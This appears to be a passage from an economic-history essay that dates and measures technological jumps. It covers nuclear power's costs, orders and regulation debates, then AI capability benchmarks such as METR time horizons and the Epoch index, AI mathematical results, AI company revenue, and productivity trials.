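A kilogram of uranium can replace 2.7 million kilograms of coal, according to The Engineer's *November 1955*. That figure assumes all the uranium splits, but a typical modern reactor splits only about 5 percent of its fuel, which lowers the ratio to roughly 130,000 to 1. Either ratio is a very large jump. As with hybrid corn, converting the jump into years of earlier progress isn't useful, because coal held no more energy per kilogram in 1950 than in 1750.

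The cost of electricity did not fall in the same way. Time's *Atomic Energy*, written in 1957 as Shippingport neared completion, put the cost of the plant's power at up to 65 mills (6.5 cents) per kilowatt-hour. Coal stations in the Ohio Valley sold electricity for 4 mills, and the national average was 7 to 8 mills.

These prices also show why a better fuel helped so little. The 4 mills covered all of a coal station's costs, including the coal, so even free fuel could not have saved its customers more than that. Shippingport was expensive because of the station itself, which by Time's figures cost $110 million for at most 100 megawatts, or at least $1,100 per kilowatt.

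British forecasts were more hopeful. In February 1956 a minister repeated an official estimate that the first commercially operated stations, due in 1960–61, would produce electricity for about 0.6 pence a unit, roughly the same as a modern coal or oil station (Hansard, 1956). The estimate was net of income from by-product plutonium, and that June a parliamentarian asked what selling price it assumed. By 1960 officials estimated that nuclear electricity would cost a third more than electricity from coal.

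The best-known forecast came from Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, who said in 1954 that nuclear electricity could be "too cheap to meter". Walker and Wellock (2010), in *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, call this a flight of fancy that neither the commission nor the industry shared. Both knew that nuclear power stations would need heavy investment.

The effect of that investment on the price of electricity is

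capital cost per kilowatt-hour = (construction cost per kilowatt × annual charge) ÷ (8,760 × capacity factor)

The annual charge is the fraction of the construction cost that the owner must recover each year. A year has 8,760 hours. The *capacity factor* is a station's actual output as a share of its maximum. This table gives average construction costs from Gillespie and colleagues, in 2010 dollars per kilowatt before interest, for stations with reactors from the two main American manufacturers.

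| Stations | General Electric | Westinghouse |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | $3,103 | $4,928 |
| Sold at a fixed price in the 1960s | $1,133 | $1,233 |
| Finished before the 1979 Three Mile Island accident | $1,363 | $1,454 |
| Finished after it | $5,971 | $4,094 |

At an annual charge of 8 percent and a capacity factor of 83.7 percent (the world average in 2025), construction cost about 1.5 cents per kilowatt-hour for the General Electric stations finished before the accident and about 6.5 cents for those finished after it. Fuel savings could not offset this increase, because fuel was already a small part of the cost.

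### The orders of the 1960s

In December 1963 General Electric agreed to build the Oyster Creek station in New Jersey for a fixed price of $66 million. At 515 megawatts, that is $128 per kilowatt. The offer beat those from suppliers of coal-fired equipment, and the Atomic Energy Commission's chairman told President Johnson that it was an "economic breakthrough".

General Electric expected to lose money on the contract but hoped it would create a market. Westinghouse made similar offers, and by the time the two companies stopped in 1966 they had sold 13 or 14 stations this way, at a loss of hundreds of millions of dollars. The buyers may well have saved money, but the manufacturers paid for part of that saving, so an estimate of the value to the whole economy has to subtract that part.

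The offers had the intended effect, as Walker and Wellock's figures show.

| Year | Reactors ordered | Share of all generating capacity ordered |
|---|---|---|
| 1965 | 4 | 17% |
| 1966 | 20 | 36% |
| 1967 | 31 | 49% |
| 1968 | 17 | 47% |

Demand for electricity was growing by about 7 percent a year, and air pollution was making coal less attractive. Some electricity companies had at first asked for nuclear bids only to bargain with coal suppliers, according to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*. But the suppliers stopped cutting prices in 1965. Even the Tennessee Valley Authority, which was close to major coalfields and paid well below the national average for fuel, chose nuclear power in 1966, according to the research institute Resources for the Future.

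These buyers had little evidence to go on. Utilities were ordering reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts when the operating ones produced around 200 or less. They had ordered 70 gigawatts by the time the first full-scale commercial stations started up, and Oyster Creek did not run until 1969. Using orders to date the economic value of nuclear power would put it at about 1966, before anyone knew what a large station cost to build or run. After 1975, utilities ordered only nine more reactors before 2000, and they later cancelled all nine.

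### A share that rose and then halved

Nuclear power supplied very little of the world's electricity in the 1960s. It grew rapidly in the 1970s and 1980s, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Global highlights for 2025* (2026), and its share peaked at 17.5 percent in 1996, according to RenewEconomy. By 2025 that share had fallen to 9 percent.

Nuclear power's share fell because other sources grew faster, even though its output reached a record in 2025. The World Nuclear Association, an industry body, puts that record at 2,702 terawatt-hours. The International Energy Agency puts it at 2,850, according to ExchangeMonitor's *Nuclear power generation set record in 2025, IEA says* (2026). To keep its 1996 share, nuclear power would have needed to supply about 5,250 terawatt-hours in 2025, nearly twice what it did.

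A logistic curve like the one Griliches fitted to hybrid corn can't describe this history, because such a curve never falls. In 1996 a forecaster could reasonably have taken 17.5 percent as a ceiling and expected nuclear power to stay near it.

### Why value came so late

The first delay was legal. Until 1954 the US government had a monopoly on nuclear technology, so no private company could build a power reactor. Even then, General Electric and Westinghouse were unwilling to sell commercial reactors without protection from the cost of an accident, which Congress provided in 1957.

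Utilities also had little reason to adopt nuclear power quickly, because American power stations were generating electricity for less than a cent per kilowatt-hour in the 1950s, according to American Heritage.

Large reactors need large grids. A small utility that bought a 1,000-megawatt station could have more power than it could sell while the station ran, and a serious shortage whenever it shut down. During the 1960s American utilities increasingly linked their networks and traded power, which made big stations practical.

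Slow construction raised costs through interest. Suppose a station costs $1 billion to build, and its owner borrows the money at 8 percent interest, in equal amounts at the end of each year of construction. If construction takes five years, the owner owes $1.17 billion when the station opens. If it takes ten, the owner owes $1.45 billion. American stations finished after 1975 took more than twice as long to build, on average, as earlier ones.

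Growth in electricity demand also fell, to an average of 2.9 percent a year between 1975 and 2000, so utilities no longer needed many of the stations they had ordered. Later, shale gas became a cheap competitor. Estimates from 2015 put the cost of electricity from new gas stations at half that of nuclear power.

### Did regulation or the technology raise costs?

AIER, a free-market American research institute, argues (2026) that activist regulation contributed to the delays and overruns, along with subsidies that encouraged too many designs and a rush to bigger stations. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, regulators required design changes even at stations already under construction. About a third of the American fleet was being built at the time, and the costs of those stations "went through the roof", according to the Breakthrough Institute's *Nuclear Costs Reconsidered*.

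In *Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors* (2016), Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus used data on 349 reactors in seven countries to test whether reactors inevitably become more expensive. They found that costs rose much less in many countries than in the United States, and fell in some countries and periods. They concluded that nuclear technology has no inherent tendency to become more expensive, because such a tendency should have raised costs sharply everywhere.

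Koomey, Hultman and Grubler (2016) dispute this in *A reply to "Historical construction costs of global nuclear power reactors"*. They point out that South Korea is the only country in the data where costs seem to have fallen in the modern era, and that its figures come from the national utility and were not independently audited. The data also leave out interest. For France, they calculate that adding interest and other missing costs raises the total from €73 billion to €106 billion. They accept that Three Mile Island raised American costs, but note that 40 percent of the country's reactor cancellations came before the accident. They attribute much of the difficulty to reactors being built on site, while solar panels and wind turbines can be mass-produced in factories at falling cost.

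*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction*, by Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues (2020), tries to measure the causes directly. Across the American industry, the cost per unit of capacity rose about 2.15-fold each time total capacity doubled. Costs also rose within each of the four main standard designs, and in three of them the first station was the cheapest, so the mixing of different designs did not cause the pattern.

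The cost of the containment building, the airtight shell around a reactor, more than doubled between 1976 and 2017. The researchers attributed about 30 percent of the increase to safety checks that interrupted work on site and another 30 percent to research and design changes. The remaining 40 percent came from other losses of productivity, such as those caused by low morale or missing tools.

The first 30 percent figure is not a reliable estimate of regulation's overall share. Some of the design changes were also for safety, and frequent rule changes can damage morale, so the true share for this building may be higher. For a whole station it could be lower, because the containment building is the largest safety structure and its direct costs are only 3 to 4 percent of the total.

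The two causes are also hard to separate because bigger reactors created new dangers. In the early 1960s, experts trusted the containment building to hold even if a small reactor's core melted. Larger cores give off more heat after shutdown, and in 1967 an expert committee concluded that a melted core could break through the containment if emergency cooling failed. Regulators then had to be much surer that the cooling would work. Utilities had chosen large reactors to save money, so part of the cost of regulation came from that choice.

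China is the best evidence that nuclear construction costs don't have to rise. *Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) finds that Chinese costs halved by the early 2000s and have stayed fairly stable since. American costs rose about tenfold between the 1960s and the 2000s. A Chinese reactor usually takes five or six years to build, roughly half as long as a French or American one. The researchers credit domestic suppliers, stable regulation and cheap state finance. But independently verified costs are scarce, and a country without China's steady demand and state-owned builders might not get the same results.

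### Naming the use and the buyer

The contrast with the bomb shows that a historian has to name the use and the buyer before dating a technology's value. The leap in energy per kilogram was valuable at once to an air force, which had to carry its bombs. It mattered to the US Navy for much the same reason, since the Navy wanted submarines that could stay under water for long periods without air or fresh fuel. Westinghouse based Shippingport's reactor on the Navy's design, but the utility's customers gained nothing from a compact fuel unless it made their electricity cheaper.

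A station's value can also depend on the buyer. Calder Hall was useful to Britain's weapons programme as soon as it produced plutonium, whatever its electricity cost. Dating its value from its power sales would miss this main purpose, but its usefulness to the weapons programme does not show that nuclear electricity was already competitive.

Some of the benefit goes to people who are not buyers. The World Nuclear Association estimates that nuclear power has avoided 43.6 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions since 1970 compared with gas, and 97.2 billion compared with coal. Coal is usually the fairer comparison for the American stations ordered in the 1960s, because it was the main alternative their buyers considered.

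## Dating AI capabilities and measuring their jumps

AI companies test their systems in private, so outsiders may learn of a new ability weeks after it first appeared. By contrast, anyone living near the Calder Hall power station could see that it had opened. The date of an AI system's first demonstration therefore depends on whose records a historian uses, as well as on what counts as working.

### Private dates and public dates

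On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 mathematical results, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture. The conjecture implies that, for many optimisation problems, improving even slightly on the standard approximate answers is NP-hard, which most computer scientists take to mean that no fast method can do it. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, links to the paper, whose file name contains the date 23 September. According to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, the company began training the model on 28 August, and by 21 September the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems. If the file name is right, the model produced the proof between 28 August and 23 September, at least 13 days before the public announcement.

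News of the proof leaked before the announcement. According to Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026), three computer scientists heard rumours and rushed to publish a milestone result of their own.

Similar delays occurred earlier in the year. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reports that in May the company shared a disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, which it had found while evaluating an unreleased model. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) reports that the ten advances came in August from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, but that the public could not use Astra until September. Readers need the internal date to know when the ability existed and the release date to know when mathematicians could use it.

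### Rare successes and human help

A company can record a first success long before its model succeeds reliably. If each attempt at a problem succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>

A model that succeeds 1 percent of the time has a 63 percent chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95 percent chance in 300. The first success is therefore weak evidence of reliability unless the company also reports how many attempts failed. OpenAI's internal model had a pass rate of up to about 48 percent on one set of selected open problems, nearly three times Astra's best result, according to Yicai's *OpenAI内部模型88小时暴力攻克千禧年数学难题* (2026). This implies a pass rate of roughly 16 percent for Astra, at which a model can produce many impressive demonstrations and still be too unreliable for a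 mathematician who needs one particular answer.

Human help makes it even harder to date a capability. In February 2026, the First Proof challenge set ten research problems with unpublished solutions, and its rules prohibited human assistance. The Stack reports that an unreleased OpenAI model may have solved five, but that researchers had prompted it along the way and kept no clear record of the exchanges. Companies' internal efforts did far better in that round than their public models, according to Scientific American. By October, there was much less human help. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most of the 372 results came from a single prompt to a single agent. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*.

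This table lists one date for each amount of help with the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether smooth three-dimensional fluid motion can break down. The dates come from Willison (2026), *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, and from the OpenAI statement he quotes.

| Criterion | Event | Date in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI helps people solve it | Breakthrough by Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge | 15 August |
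| AI agents solve it | OpenAI's agents finish after 88 hours | 5 September |
| A computer checks the proof | OpenAI completes the formal version | 6 September |
| Outsiders can read it | OpenAI publishes | 8 September |

Buckmaster and Alpöge had worked for almost a year with AI tools from Anthropic and OpenAI. OpenAI's agents took less than four days, but the company started them only after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems. It also could not rule out that anonymised data from the pair's use of its products had helped to improve its models. 5 September is therefore a good date for when agents produced the proof, but a less good one for when AI did so without any human contribution.

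### What the mathematical results date

The Unique Games proof shows that by 23 September 2026 at least one AI system could prove a conjecture that specialists had worked on for years. OpenAI also supplied a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026), Aaronson wrote that none of the AI results with Lean certificates had needed retraction, while several without them had. A historian should therefore prefer the certified results.

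The date of the proof does not show when people came to understand it. When OpenAI released the 372 results, almost nobody had understood any of them. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had long worked towards the conjecture, found the paper impossible to read without AI help. The Atlantic cable was in a similar state on 5 August 1858, when current was crossing the ocean but nobody could yet read a message.

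A famous proof, like Deep Blue's victory at chess, shows that AI has crossed a threshold. AI can cross a threshold through steady progress as well as through a sudden jump, so the proof doesn't measure how fast AI was improving.

The November results add some evidence of repeatability. On 23 November Anthropic published a proof that VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP problem, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Aaronson (2026), in *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen*, notes that the two proofs establish different lower bounds on the size of the calculation required, so the second was not simply a copy. At least two companies therefore had this level of ability by then. Either could have had its proof earlier, since 23 November is only the publication date.

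One of the results can be measured as a performance jump. The time needed to multiply two large *n*-by-*n* matrices grows roughly as *n*<sup>ω</sup>, and mathematicians have lowered the best known ω since Volker Strassen reached 2.807 in 1969. It was 2.3755 in 1990 and 2.3713 in 2024. OpenAI's October release lowered it to 2.25, and on 24 November the company proved that no lower value is possible, as Aaronson wrote the next day.

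A straight line from 1969 to 2024 falls by 0.0079 a year, so the new value is about 13 years early. A line from 1990 falls so slowly that the same value is nearly 1,000 years early. Both figures exceed AI Impacts' ten-year threshold, but they describe a jump in matrix multiplication. The AI that found the method may have improved abruptly or gradually, and only a series that measures AI systems would show which.

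### METR's time horizon

The research organisation METR introduced such a series in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). Its *50% time horizon* is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that a model completes half the time. METR times people on a set of software and research tasks, runs each model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)<sup>*β*</sup>)

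where *t* is the human time, *h* is the model's horizon and *β* describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half. If *β* is 1, the same model reaches 80 percent only on tasks a quarter as long. A five-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for five hours, since it may finish much faster than a person.

METR at first found that AI time horizons doubled about every seven months. In August 2025, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in 2025, and reported no very large jumps. After METR revised its tasks in January 2026, the post *METR Time Horizons* calculated growth of about tenfold a year, a large increase in the growth rate from threefold a year before 2024.

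Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, is a good test of whether there was a jump as well. Its predecessor, Opus 4.5, had a horizon of about five hours. Opus 4.6 came out two and a half months later with a horizon of about 12 hours, according to Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. For a series that doubles at a steady rate, the exponential formula used for the Great Eastern becomes

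months early = doubling time × log<sub>2</sub>(new value ÷ last record) − months since the last record

The increase is log<sub>2</sub>(12 ÷ 5), or 1.26 doublings. At 210 days (6.9 months) per doubling, that is 8.7 months of progress. Subtracting the 2.5 months that had passed leaves 6.2 months.

METR's 95 percent confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The table repeats the calculation for both ends of that interval and for faster trends. Negative numbers mean the model was late relative to the trend.

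| Trend before Opus 4.6 | Months early at 5.3 hours | At 12 hours | At 66 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 210 days | −1.9 | 6.2 | 23.2 |
| Doubling every 135 days | −2.1 | 3.1 | 14.0 |
| Tenfold each year | −2.2 | 2.1 | 10.9 |

Opus 4.6 was probably a few months ahead of trend, but it could have been on trend or slightly behind. The true uncertainty is wider, because the calculation treats METR's five-hour estimate for Opus 4.5 as exact, when its interval ran from under two hours to more than 20. The faster trends are the fairer comparison, since progress had already sped up before Opus 4.6 appeared.

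None of these figures is close to ten years, but that threshold is almost meaningless for a series that grows this fast. Even if growth were threefold a year, ten years of progress would be a factor of about 59,000. At that rate, a model ten years ahead of Opus 4.5 would have to complete tasks that take one person nearly 150 working years.

The intervals are wide because METR's January task set contained relatively few tasks that the newest models could not do, as METR (2026) acknowledged, and with so few failures it is hard to tell a strong model from a very strong one. In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title also describes these capabilities as "getting harder to measure".

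Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months but attributes it to METR's original plot, where the estimate was seven months. If the 12-hour record had doubled every four months, it would have reached about 57 hours nine months later, though this is only an extrapolation. In the November tests, models also performed much worse on tasks where success is a matter of judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

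ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every variation. But a plausible systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This matters less for dating a jump, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount doesn't change the ratio between two models' horizons.

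Unevenness in the time-horizon scale does not cancel out when two models are compared. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are nearly all equally hard for AI. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A modest improvement could carry a model across the 2-to-30-minute range and look like a jump, but the step from 5 to 12 hours lies outside that range.

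### Epoch's capabilities index

The research group Epoch AI takes a different approach and combines many benchmarks into one number, the *Epoch Capabilities Index*. Any single benchmark stops being informative once models score close to 100 percent. The index gets around this by estimating each model's capability *C* together with each benchmark's difficulty *D*, using a curve of the form

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e<sup>−*a*(*C* − *D*)</sup>)

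where *a* is how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model that scores 50 percent on a hard test gets a higher *C* than one that scores 50 percent on an easy test. Two models that never took the same test can still be compared, as long as other models link their tests together.

The index's units are arbitrary. When Epoch launched it in 2025, it set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In December 2025, Epoch reported that the best score had risen by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards. At the later rate, a model five points above the trend is about four months early. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that these two models were at the top of the index by November 2026, although neither met Epoch's standard for its own employees.

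METR has reported a further acceleration on AECI, a benchmark index that Anthropic uses for its own models. It estimated that scores had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the gain by speeding up research, but it had no decisive evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers can't easily check this judgement. The 1.9 should not be multiplied by Epoch's earlier near-doubling, since the two figures come from different indexes and cover different models.

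*General capability* (Lewis, 2026) raises a more basic objection to all such figures. One degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but nobody has shown that one point on an AI index is always the same amount of capability. If it isn't, the index can rank models but can't show whether the latest improvement was larger than the one before, so claims that progress has doubled or stalled could both depend on how the index's designers spaced its scale.

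This objection is strong against claims about capability in general, but weaker against a claim that names its measure, such as "the length of software tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate grew faster in 2025 than in 2024". Agreement between indexes also weakens the objection a little, but many indexes use the same benchmarks and would share their distortions.

### Two dates don't make a trend

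A series with too few measurements can hide when a change happened. The forecasting platform Metaculus compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. The professionals led by 20 points per question in spring 2025. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (December 2026) puts their lead at 0.26 points on questions from May to August 2026, a statistical tie. These two results alone would not show that the gap had already become similarly small by spring 2026.

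This change may not be a jump. The bots could have gained about 1.7 points every month for a year, which would be fast, steady progress, or nothing for eleven months and then 20 points from one new model, which would be a jump in level. Comparisons a year apart can't distinguish the two. Some of the change may also come from the questions, which differ from round to round. Scores from the months in between would help, as would running the older bots on the newer questions, provided they had no access to the answers. A few extra scores might still not be enough, as with the two contests before AlexNet.

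### How pass-or-fail scoring creates jumps

The scoring rule can also make gradual improvement look abrupt. Suppose a model must get all 100 steps of a task right, and errors are independent. If the error rate per step halves with each new version, the model's scores are as follows.

| Error rate per step | Steps correct | Whole tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | 92% | 0.02% |
| 4% | 96% | 2% |
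| 2% | 98% | 13% |
| 1% | 99% | 37% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 61% |
| 0.25% | 99.75% | 78% |

Measured by completed tasks, two versions look nearly useless before performance rises suddenly, even though the error rate shows the same improvement each time.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo made this argument about language models in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023). Earlier researchers had reported that some abilities appeared suddenly as models grew. On arithmetic problems, the sudden rise mostly disappeared when the scorer counted how many symbols were wrong instead of requiring the whole answer to be exactly right.

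METR's tasks are also mostly scored as success or failure, but the time horizon is less affected by this problem because it combines tasks of many lengths. In the simple model above, the number of steps an AI system can complete half the time is about 0.69 divided by its per-step error rate. Halving the error rate doubles the horizon, so if the error rate halves at regular intervals, the horizon grows exponentially at a steady rate. The same progress would look abrupt in a test that used tasks of only one length.

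The reply is that the pass-or-fail score is the right one for some purposes. A bridge design with one fatal mistake is unusable, and a proof with a gap does not prove the theorem. A user who needs 100 correct steps gets almost nothing from the first two versions in the table and a great deal from the last two, so the abrupt change is real for that user, and partial credit can hide it. Lewis adds that the useful threshold is sometimes very low, since a system that made scientific breakthroughs on a small fraction of its attempts would already be transformative.

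But a task that looks pass-or-fail often has intermediate results that people value. The Riemann hypothesis states that all the nontrivial zeros of a certain function lie on one line. Its status changed from unproved to proved in a single step on 20 November 2026, when Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved it. An earlier AI proof had already reduced the maximum distance a zero could be from the line from 1/2 to 3/8, so progress measured by that distance came in two steps. Aaronson writes that the earlier result already carried most of the full hypothesis's implications for number theory.

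## Measuring the economic and military value of AI

AI companies' sales grew extremely fast for most of 2026, but studies of firms and workers who use AI have mostly found small or uneven gains. Both can be true because customers often pay for a tool before they know how much it helps.

### What the revenue figures count

OpenAI ended November 2026 with annualised revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and about 20 percent below its target. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI’s revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2’s disappointing debut*, takes these figures from a Wall Street Journal report that relied on anonymous sources.

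*Annualised revenue*, or run rate, is the revenue of a short period scaled up to a year. A company that takes in $4.2 billion in one month has a run rate of about $50 billion, whatever it earned in the other eleven. OpenAI declined to tell Forlini how it calculates its run rate. *OpenAI’s Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the company adds income from active subscriptions to a yearly projection of how much customers will use its products. If so, part of the $50 billion is a forecast.

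Quarterly accounts are better evidence, and Anthropic published its own before it sold shares to the public in November. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that revenue rose from $1.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025 to $11.6 billion in the second quarter of 2026 and $17 billion in the third. *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026) gives $4.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026. Multiplying the third quarter's revenue by four gives an annual rate of $68 billion, but if the fourth quarter only matched the third, revenue for the whole of 2026 would be about $50 billion.

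Companies also count sales differently. If a customer pays $100 for an AI service through a cloud company that keeps $20, Anthropic records $100 of revenue and lists the $20 as an expense, while OpenAI, on certain partner sales, records only its own $80. In September 2026 several news outlets put OpenAI's annualised revenue at $70 billion. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, explains that this figure was an attempt to restate OpenAI's revenue by Anthropic's method, for investors who wanted to compare the two. A graph that combined it with the October figure, which was $20 billion lower, would show a 29 percent fall that never happened.

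The larger figure is closer to what buyers spend, so it measures sales better. However, adding it to the cloud companies' revenue could count the partners' share twice.

Use can also grow while revenue stays flat if prices are falling, as they did for penicillin. Epoch AI reported in September 2026 that the price of AI was falling 13-fold a year. If OpenAI's prices fell that fast, two months of flat revenue would mean that use had grown about 53 percent. The true increase is probably much smaller, since many customers move to better models instead of paying less for the old ones. By Nolan's account, price cuts and discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. That is 3.5 percent of third-quarter revenue, whereas a 13-fold annual fall would nearly halve prices in three months.

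Even perfect sales figures would miss the benefit to people who use free versions.

### Why data centre spending is a cost

Spending on data centres is a cost of producing AI, so a historian should subtract it from the benefits instead of counting it as one. In the third quarter Anthropic's operating expenses rose to $17.5 billion, slightly more than its revenue, mainly because it rented computing power at short notice and high prices. It had also committed to about $895.4 billion of spending, most of it on computing and infrastructure. If the same computing had cost twice as much, total spending would have been far larger, but customers would have been no better off.

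Williams calculates that Anthropic needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars to recoup its commitments. These commitments are evidence of what the company expects, much as the reactor orders of 1966 showed what electricity companies expected before any large station had run. Share prices are also forecasts. Landymore reports that Anthropic went public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, but investors also paid high prices for shares in the first Atlantic cable a few weeks before it failed.

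Building data centres can make AI's effect on the economy look larger than it is. National accounts treat a new data centre as investment, which raises measured output in the year it is built even if it then stands idle. Statisticians subtract imported chips, so output rises by less than the amount spent. Growth during a building boom is therefore weak evidence that AI has made anyone more productive.

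### Who uses AI, and how much

In September 2023, 3.7 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they had recently used AI to produce goods or services. By the autumn of 2025, the share was about 10 percent. The bureau then changed its question to ask about AI in any business function, and the share rose to about 17 percent within weeks. Most of that last increase must come from the new wording.

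Other surveys give much higher figures. Yotzov, Barrero, Bloom and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed almost 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that about 70 percent of firms used AI. The Census Bureau's sample includes many very small firms, which probably explains much of the difference.

Individuals took up AI faster than most firms did. *The State of Generative AI Adoption in 2025* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2025) found that 54.6 percent of American adults under 65 used generative AI in August 2025, up from 44.6 percent a year earlier. But workers used it for only 5.7 percent of their working hours. Comin and Mestieri found a similar contrast between countries, where a technology could arrive quickly and still be little used.

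The users estimated that AI saved them time equal to 1.6 percent of all working hours in the economy. The three economists calculated from this that AI could have raised American productivity by up to 1.3 percent since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Their calculation depends on people knowing how much time AI saves them, and one of the best-known trials suggests that people may misjudge this.

### Trials with workers

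Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR recruited 16 experienced programmers to work on 246 real tasks in large software projects they already knew well. For each task, the researchers chose at random whether the programmer could use AI. Tasks took 19 percent longer with AI. The programmers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20 percent.

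A much larger set of experiments had the opposite result. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, studied 4,867 programmers at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company. Each company gave a random group access to an AI coding assistant. Those with access completed 26 percent more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points, and less experienced programmers gained more.

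Differences between the trials help reconcile their results. METR's programmers knew their projects so well that an AI assistant could add little, and METR measured time per task. Cui and colleagues counted submitted code changes, which can rise if programmers split their work into smaller pieces. Neither trial is a good guide to current models, because both used tools from early 2025 or before.

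METR tried to update its result but had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In February 2026 it reported that programmers from the first trial now finished tasks 18 percent faster with AI, with a range from 38 percent faster to 9 percent slower. Newly recruited programmers were only 4 percent faster, and that range also included zero. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. AI is likely to help most on those tasks, so the trial probably understates the gain. The participants' reluctance is some evidence that AI is valuable to them, although the first trial showed that programmers can like a tool that slows them down.

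### Looking for gains in the wider economy

Workers who save time by using AI do not necessarily produce more. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations that AI seemed likely to affect, and linked their answers to official records of pay and hours. Users reported saving about 3 percent of their time. The study found no effect on earnings or hours, and ruled out average effects of more than 1 percent. The surveys date from 2023 and 2024, before AI agents could do much on their own.

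In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 80 percent of firms reported that AI had affected neither their productivity nor their employment over the previous three years. The executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4 percent over the next three. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) describes a later, cruder analysis with a similar result. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo found that profit margins and inflation-adjusted revenue per worker were flat at 493 large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms.

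Flat margins are weak evidence that AI has no value, since competition can force firms to pass savings on to customers. The flat revenue per worker is stronger evidence, but a few of the 493 companies could still have made large gains that barely changed the average.

AI may already have reduced employment among young workers in some occupations. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records covering millions of Americans and found that employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13 percent relative to less exposed jobs since late 2022. The comparison allowed for shocks that hit a whole firm at once, but it is less able to exclude other changes that affected the same occupations, such as the end of the technology industry's hiring boom. A fall in employment also does not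 measure economic value. It could mean that firms now get the same work done for less, or only that they expect to.

### From a benchmark score to finished work

The gains may be small partly because a model can score well on benchmarks and still produce work that nobody would accept. Epoch tested this with tasks from its own office. In the October 2026 round, which Mantell and Stewart (2026) describe in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-centre research and study planning. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and about as much background as a new employee would get. It had one attempt and no human help.

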